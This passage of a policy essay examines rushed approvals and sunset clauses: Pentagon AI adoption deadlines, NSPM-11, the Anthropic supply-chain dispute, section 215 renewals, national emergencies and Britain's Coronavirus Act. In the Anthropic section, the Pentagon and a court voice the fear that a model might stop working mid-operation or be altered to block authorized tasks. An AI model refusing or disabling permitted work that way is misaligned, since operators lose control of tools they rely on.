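The 30-day target is often reasonable for office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) lists planning, policy, logistics, administration and travel forms among the uses of ChatGPT. A clerk can usually spot and correct a mistake in a form. The greater danger is a leak of sensitive information, which nobody can undo. The security approval examines this risk, and both new models passed the department's check for sensitive but unclassified data. If that check stays, a month may be enough to test a routine update.

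Targeting differs on nearly every relevant question. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building, so K, the harm that withdrawal cannot undo, is very large. The person approving a target may have only minutes to decide and may see only the evidence the software has selected. The people harmed by a mistake have no part in the decision. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is meant to use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A security approval would provide almost no evidence about whether such agents choose the right targets.

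The deadline is also harder to justify in peacetime. In a war, each week without a useful targeting tool may lead to soldiers' deaths. But Hegseth told officials to act "as if" the country were at war. In peacetime the same delay does much less harm, because nobody is using the tool to attack anyone, so that is the best time to test. Nobody knows how long peace will last, however, and the Iran campaign began within two months. Units also need time to train with new tools. Both points favour starting tests early and running them alongside training, much as the Marine Corps tied its later orders for armoured vehicles to test results. The memorandum sets no such condition for moving a model from exercises to live targeting.

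### NSPM-11 and the directive on autonomous weapons

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and groups its policies under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption policies require agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and the assurance policies require them to test AI systems and ensure that the systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

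Kane and Chaudhry argue that NSPM-11 puts no office in charge of assurance and directs no funding to it. This is partly unfair, because NSPM-11 assigns the testing methods to named officials. They also attribute a 30-day rule to NSPM-11, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's memorandum. Their point about funding is stronger, because the order to adopt models took effect immediately, while the test range depends on future funding.

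Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changes. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks it keeps more of President Biden's policy than it changes, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum drops the earlier policy's requirements for several layers of review before deployment. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

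NSPM-11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but their designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review for an "urgent military need", but not the legal review.

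The update's definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more than the strictness of its rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon. At present, software that recommends 1,000 targets can fall outside the definition if a person approves each one, even when that person has almost no time to think.

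### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Claude was the first of the most advanced commercial models to run on classified military networks. Anthropic's contract terms banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion.

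Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label usually applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 6 March, during the Iran campaign, the department ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will not stop working during an operation because its maker disapproves. Officials also argue that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

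The courts have split on the designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks it considered authorized. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation.

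On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported the request, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026). They call the designation a pretext because the department announced the penalty on social media before beginning any formal process. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

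Hegseth created most of the urgency in this dispute. The January memorandum had allowed until 8 July to put "any lawful use" into contracts, so it did not require an answer by 27 February. Anthropic complains that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The law lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest demands immediate action, but that urgency is hard to reconcile with using Anthropic's software for up to 180 more days. The department may well have needed that long to replace software it was using in a war, but in that case it could probably have taken a week or two to hear the company's reply.

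A narrower contract might have met the department's most urgent concern. NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could accept that condition and still refuse to sell its model for autonomous weapons, and the department could buy from someone else for that purpose. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon reached agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks.

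### End dates and outside reviewers

Hegseth's memorandum sets no limit on how long the Barrier Removal Board's waivers last, and the waivers have no outside reviewer. The memorandum also doesn't require the board to publish them or report them to Congress, so outsiders can't easily tell which checks the board has removed. The 30-day target has no end date or outside reviewer either.

Permission to skip a test need not expire, but NSPM-11 sets stricter terms for a different exception. It tells agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, including the ban on disabling systems. An agency can keep such a supplier for up to a year at a time, but must report the exception within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers, who are outside the Pentagon but within the administration.

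Hegseth must review Directive 3000.09 every year, but NSPM-11 names no outsider to check that review. The Anthropic designation has had the most independent scrutiny, from two federal courts. GAO has examined the cuts to the test office but can't order the Pentagon to restore the posts. The office is now analysing its own workload after questions from Congress.

Congress has added some checks that the board cannot waive. The defense law for 2026 required the department to review the security of its AI systems and report by 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The law also created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating AI, as *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that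 Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the next defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In late October, Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). If Kelly's provision becomes law, neither the board nor the deputy secretary could waive it unless Congress wrote in an exception.

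## Emergency laws with end dates

Legislators who doubt an emergency power but fear refusing it often grant it for a limited time. Under a sunset clause, their rushed decision stands until a set date, when they must decide whether to renew the power and should have more evidence and less fear. These clauses have a mixed record. Congress extended section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, at least eight times and changed it substantially only twice. American presidents have kept one national emergency in effect since 1979. End dates have worked best where the government could lose the renewal vote and the people voting knew how it had used the power.

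### Section 215 and its renewals

President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Section 215 made it easier for the FBI to demand business records in intelligence investigations, with approval from a special court that sits in secret. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes two main changes. The FBI had been limited to records from four kinds of business, including storage and vehicle-rental firms, but could now demand "any tangible thing" from anyone. It also no longer needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent, and only had to state that it wanted the records for an authorized investigation.

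Congress gave the section an end date of 31 December 2005. The main extensions were:

| End date reached | What Congress did | Change to section 215 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Extended to February 2006 | None |
| Early 2006 | Extended to December 2009 | FBI must show that records are relevant; recipients can challenge orders |
| December 2009 | Extended to February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | Extended to February 2011 | None |
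| February 2011 | Extended to May 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | Extended to June 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then extended to December 2019 | Ban on bulk collection |
| December 2019 | Extended to March 2020 | None |
| March 2020 | Let it lapse | Returned to the rules of October 2001 |

Two other surveillance powers came to share these dates. One was the "lone wolf" provision of 2004, which let investigators target a foreign terrorism suspect without linking the suspect to any group. In September 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never used this power in an investigation, yet Congress kept renewing it for another decade. A sunset clause is meant to make legislators confront evidence like this, but nearly five years without use had no visible effect on their decision. An unused power may still be worth keeping for a rare case.

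### What members knew when they voted

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting phone records in bulk soon after the attacks, under presidential authorizations that had to be renewed every 30 to 45 days. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006, two months after Congress had renewed section 215, the secret court accepted the section as the legal basis for the programme. David Medine, who chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, told Congress that the government should have made its plan to use section 215 this way public during the 2006 debate (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014).

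Before the extensions of 2010 and 2011, the intelligence and judiciary committees received the court's order. Other members could at best read a short briefing paper in a secure room, and they could not copy it or take their notes away. The paper described the programme but did not explain how section 215 could authorize it. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not offer even this paper to all House members. The end date guaranteed that members would vote on the extension, but many of them voted without knowing what they were extending.

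The programme also had a much shorter time limit of its own. Each court order lasted about 90 days, so by June 2013 the government had needed nearly 30 of them. But frequent renewal added little scrutiny, because the judges heard only from the government, nobody outside could respond, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013.

The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The oversight board then investigated. It should have reviewed the programme earlier, but for most of the programme's life it could not. Although Congress had set up the board in its current form in 2007, it had no quorum until August 2012, and its chairman took office only days before the first stories appeared.

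The board, which had access to classified files, found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board concluded that section 215 did not authorize the programme and that the government should end it. Two of the five members opposed ending it.

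The board's test was hard to meet, since intelligence often adds only a small piece to a case that other evidence decides. The board did credit the records with supplying extra leads on known suspects and with showing that some foreign plots had no American connection. However, the leads largely duplicated what the FBI was finding by other means, and the loss of privacy was large. Analysts could follow contacts from a suspicious number through three steps, or "hops". If every phone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 65,640 numbers. The board recommended a limit of two hops as an interim measure, which would cut that to 1,640.

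### Separating the end date from the disclosures

Three votes help to show what the end date and public knowledge of the programme each contributed. In May 2011 section 215 had an end date, but the public did not know about the programme, and Congress extended the section unchanged, by 72 votes to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House. In November 2014 the public knew about the programme, but the end date was more than six months away. A reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. On 2 June 2015, after the disclosures and with the power already lapsed, the Senate passed a reform by 67 votes to 32.

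The 2014 elections had also changed the Senate's membership. Fox News' *Here are the surveillance laws that expired* notes that an appeals court had recently ruled that section 215 could not fairly be read to support bulk collection. That ruling might eventually have ended the programme without Congress. Most likely, the disclosures created the demand for reform and the end date gave reformers the leverage to get it. Because the power was expiring, its supporters, rather than the reformers, had to find enough votes, and they had to accept limits to get them.

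The 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, required each request to identify something specific, such as a person, account or device, so the government could no longer ask for everything from one phone company or one state. In terrorism cases it could still get the call records of a suspect and the suspect's contacts. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records from this smaller programme because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, reports the board's finding that the programme led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019.

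By March 2020 Congress had good reason to end the call-records programme, but it did not clearly decide to. The House passed a bill to end the programme and renew the rest of section 215. The Senate passed a different version in May by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). The two houses never agreed on a text, so the wider power to obtain business records, which the FBI considered extremely useful, lapsed along with a programme that few people still defended. Investigations begun before the end date could still use the old rules.

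### National emergencies that presidents renew

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to end forgotten emergencies. A Senate committee had found four still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared during the 1933 banking crisis, as Little recounts for History.com. The Act ended all four and limited new ones to one year, but let the president renew them by publishing a notice.

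Forty-eight national emergencies were in force in early 2026, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Presidents had declared 89 under the National Emergencies Act by September 2025, according to UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025), so more than half had not ended. The oldest concerns Iranian government property and dates from the hostage crisis of November 1979. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists nine others from before the end of September 2001 that were still in effect. It also records that another Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the government carried on as before.

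The count makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Eight of those ten old emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents mainly use to impose economic sanctions. Congress has often supported these sanctions, and ending the emergency would remove their legal basis. But a policy that has lasted 47 years is no longer a response to an emergency, and Congress could put it into ordinary law.

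Congress was supposed to check unjustified renewals. Under the original Act, both houses could end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot take this kind of legal action without presenting the measure to the president. Congress then changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force if the president wants it. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls that majority effectively insurmountable. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

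The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the Congressional Record carried four renewals on 5 November 2026, when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds. The renewals did not need a vote, so a full chamber would have made no legal difference.

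Diamond's clearest example of strategic urgency is the national energy emergency, which Trump declared in January 2025, saying the country produced too little energy. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Meanwhile, the administration obstructed wind power, and its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned capacity. An official who feared a shortage would be unlikely to block this much new supply, although the government could reasonably prefer coal because it does not depend on the weather. Trump renewed the emergency a year later without further explanation.

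### The Supreme Court's tariff decision

Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do decide what powers it gives the president. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize them (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, and Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished this from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

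The ruling left the emergencies in place, and the Court did not find that they were false. The tariffs had also run for about a year before they were stopped. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the government had collected over $130 billion by then, and that replacement tariffs followed within hours under section 122 of another trade law. Section 122 limits tariffs to 15%, and they expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling therefore left the president relying on a power with firmer limits than the earlier one, whose end date was easily renewed.

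### The Coronavirus Act and the rules outside it

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years. Under pressure from MPs, ministers also agreed that the House of Commons would vote every six months on whether to continue them. If the Commons voted no, the government had to end the powers within 21 days. A simple majority in one chamber could therefore stop them, which is not possible in the American Congress.

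The government won the first vote by 330 to 24 and the second by 484 to 76, and in October 2021 nobody forced a count. MPs had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a package, which included emergency registration of nurses, changes to sick pay and detention of people who might be infectious. Prosecutors had reviewed charges brought under the detention powers in the first year and found that every one was wrong. An MP who wanted to end those powers in March 2021 would also have had to vote to end the emergency registration of nurses. A separate vote on each power would have taken longer, but Parliament could have spared more than the 90 minutes it gave the first debate.

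The votes also did not cover the most intrusive rules. Ministers imposed lockdowns in England mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which lets them make urgent regulations first and seek Parliament's approval later. The first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. There was a strong case for acting at once in March, but by the autumn ministers had had months to prepare and still published some rules only hours before they took effect. The Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, accused the government of treating the House with contempt. Matt Hancock then promised a vote before significant national restrictions came into force "wherever possible".

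The two-year limit worked for most of the Act. The government ended some powers early and let most of the rest expire in March 2022. It extended a few, including those on remote court hearings, while Parliament considered permanent replacements. But the Act's end date was a poor measure of Parliament's control over the pandemic rules, because most of those rules were made under a different law.

### Emergency authorizations without an end date

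The American declarations that allowed emergency use of unapproved Covid-19 products, on less evidence than normal approval requires, had no fixed end date. FDA's *FAQs* distinguish them from the better-known public health emergency, which the health secretary extended 90 days at a time until it ended on 11 May 2023. The end of that emergency did not affect the declarations, because they continue until the secretary ends them.

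On 30 June 2026 the health department announced that the declarations would end on 26 December 2026 for devices, which include tests, and on 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products such as vaccines. According to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), the department's reason was that approved treatments are now broadly available. The declaration for drugs will have lasted more than seven years, four of them after the public health emergency ended.

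Ending the declarations in May 2023 without notice could have removed useful tests and treatments from sale. The department has now given device makers almost six months, and drug makers almost a year, to seek full approval. But it could have given the same notice much earlier. Without an end date, companies had less reason to pay for the studies that approval requires, and the department did not regularly have to explain why it was continuing the exception.

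A review date with a long transition would have been safer than a fixed cut-off, because in 2020 nobody knew how long the products would be needed. The law still does not require a fixed end date. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026), effective from 31 August, allows emergency use of pain drugs for military casualties and gives no end date.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to make renewal harder each time. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, was mainly concerned with mass detention after a terrorist attack. The scheme works as follows:

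1. The executive can act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority can then approve the emergency for two or three months.
3. An extension of two months requires 60% of the votes, and the next requires 70%.
4. Every further two-month extension requires 80%.

Opposition parties would also hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. Ackerman included this rule because a government that needs opposition votes has a stronger motive to hide its mistakes. The rule addresses the weakness in the early renewals of section 215, when the executive controlled what most members of Congress could learn.

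The thresholds would have changed the history of that section even without Snowden's leaks. In May 2011 the extension won 76% of the votes cast in the Senate but only 62% in the House, so a 70% rule would have defeated it. An 80% rule would also have defeated the reformed version of 2015, which won 68% in the Senate and 79% in the House. Leaders facing a higher threshold would have bargained for more votes, which might have produced an earlier reform. But the rule is severe. With an 80% threshold, 21 senators could end a power that the other 79 thought necessary.

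Ackerman accepts that risk because an overwhelming majority could still respond to a continuing danger. Poland's constitution, by contrast, allows only one extension of an emergency, which Ackerman thinks invites governments to break the law if the danger persists. South Africa has a simpler version of the rising majority, requiring 60% after the first few months. But when Ackerman wrote, the governing African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%) and could have met that threshold alone.

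A small minority might also use its veto to demand concessions on unrelated matters. Some scholars reject separate emergency rules altogether. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticized the readiness to set the ordinary Constitution aside in times of danger in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, published in the same journal. Ackerman answers this kind of objection by arguing that courts tend to give way during a panic, and their rulings can then make emergency measures look normal for decades.

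### Evidence from other laws and countries

American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. They can skip this step for "good cause", when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), GAO estimated from a sample of final rules that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a proposal. They cited good cause for 77% of those, or roughly a quarter of all major rules. Some of the rules left agencies no choice or faced a deadline set by Congress, so these figures don't measure false urgency.

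More worryingly, GAO found that agencies often left later review unfinished. They invited comments after the fact on 77 of the 123 major rules in the sample that had skipped the proposal stage, but for 26 of those 77 they had neither responded to the comments nor issued a follow-up rule. Without an end date, the rules stayed in force whether or not anyone read the comments, so agencies had little reason to finish the review.

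The broadest evidence on emergencies comes from Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree*, which covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the usual annual risk were 4%, the risk during an emergency would be 7%. The study can't show how much of this difference the emergency powers caused. A war or an economic collapse can lead to an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and leaders who already want more power are more likely to declare an emergency. The main result also doesn't show whether end dates reduce the risk.

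There is less research on sunset clauses. In a 2010 study of such clauses in antiterrorism laws, John Finn was sceptical that they produce the careful deliberation their supporters promise. Britain's experience supports his view. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, with a six-month limit. It renewed or replaced the Act for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how the French parliament, after a shorter period, made several emergency powers permanent just before they were due to expire in 2017.

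Canada is a counterexample. Its 2001 antiterrorism law included powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning that would lapse after five years unless Parliament extended them. The police had hardly used them, and in 2007 the House of Commons, where the government lacked a majority, voted 159 to 124 against extending them. Parliament restored the powers in 2013, again with an end date. The cases in this section are well known rather than representative, so they can't show how often sunset clauses lead to real revision.

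American states have used sunset clauses more systematically, to review their own agencies. Colorado began in 1976 and 35 other states followed within five years, but about a third had repealed or suspended their schemes by 1990, partly because the reviews took a lot of time. Texas kept its scheme and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies. The staff of a permanent commission study each agency before the legislature votes, generally every 12 years. The Texas example suggests that a sunset clause needs someone with the time and duty to prepare the evidence, although closing a licensing board is politically easier than ending a counterterrorism power.

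### When the end date becomes the emergency

Critics object that an end date can create the haste it was meant to correct. As the date approaches, supporters of the power can argue that there is no time for amendments because the country will be unprotected once the power expires. In May 2011 President Obama was in France when Congress finished the extension, and he had a machine in Washington sign it minutes before the deadline. In March 2020 the House passed its renewal days before the end date, with no committee session to revise the bill and no amendments on the floor. The digital-rights group EFF (2020) joined four senators in asking for a proper debate. Congress had created this urgency itself, since it chose the date and knew it months in advance.

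One reply is that missing the deadline is often less dangerous than it sounds. Existing investigations could continue under the old rules, so a lapse of a few days in section 215 would affect only new ones, and the FBI had other ways to obtain many records. In the earlier formula, the one-time loss L was small. Legislators who know this can let a power lapse briefly while they finish the debate, as they did in 2015. Where even a short gap would be dangerous, they can pass a brief extension. The Congressional Record (2020) shows that the Senate approved a 77-day extension on 16 March, although the House did not take it up. Repeated short extensions can also become a way to avoid the decision, however, as they did in 2010 and 2011.

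Deadline pressure can also help reformers, and it tends to favour whichever side is readier to accept a lapse. In 2015 the people who most valued the surveillance powers were afraid of losing them, so they made concessions. British MPs would not risk losing the whole Coronavirus Act, so ministers conceded little. A clause that lets legislators end one power and keep the others would make a threat to refuse renewal more credible. An independent report due six months before the end date would also help, because members could debate the evidence before the deadline became pressing.

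Current American proposals combine several of these ideas. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start limiting the president's powers now. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), the plan Somin wrote with Joshua Braver would make emergency powers expire after a short period, require congressional approval and have courts examine emergencies more closely. Congress has the authority to do much of this because, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, most of the president's emergency powers come from laws it passed. But Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill, so supporters would need the same two-thirds majority they now need to end an emergency.
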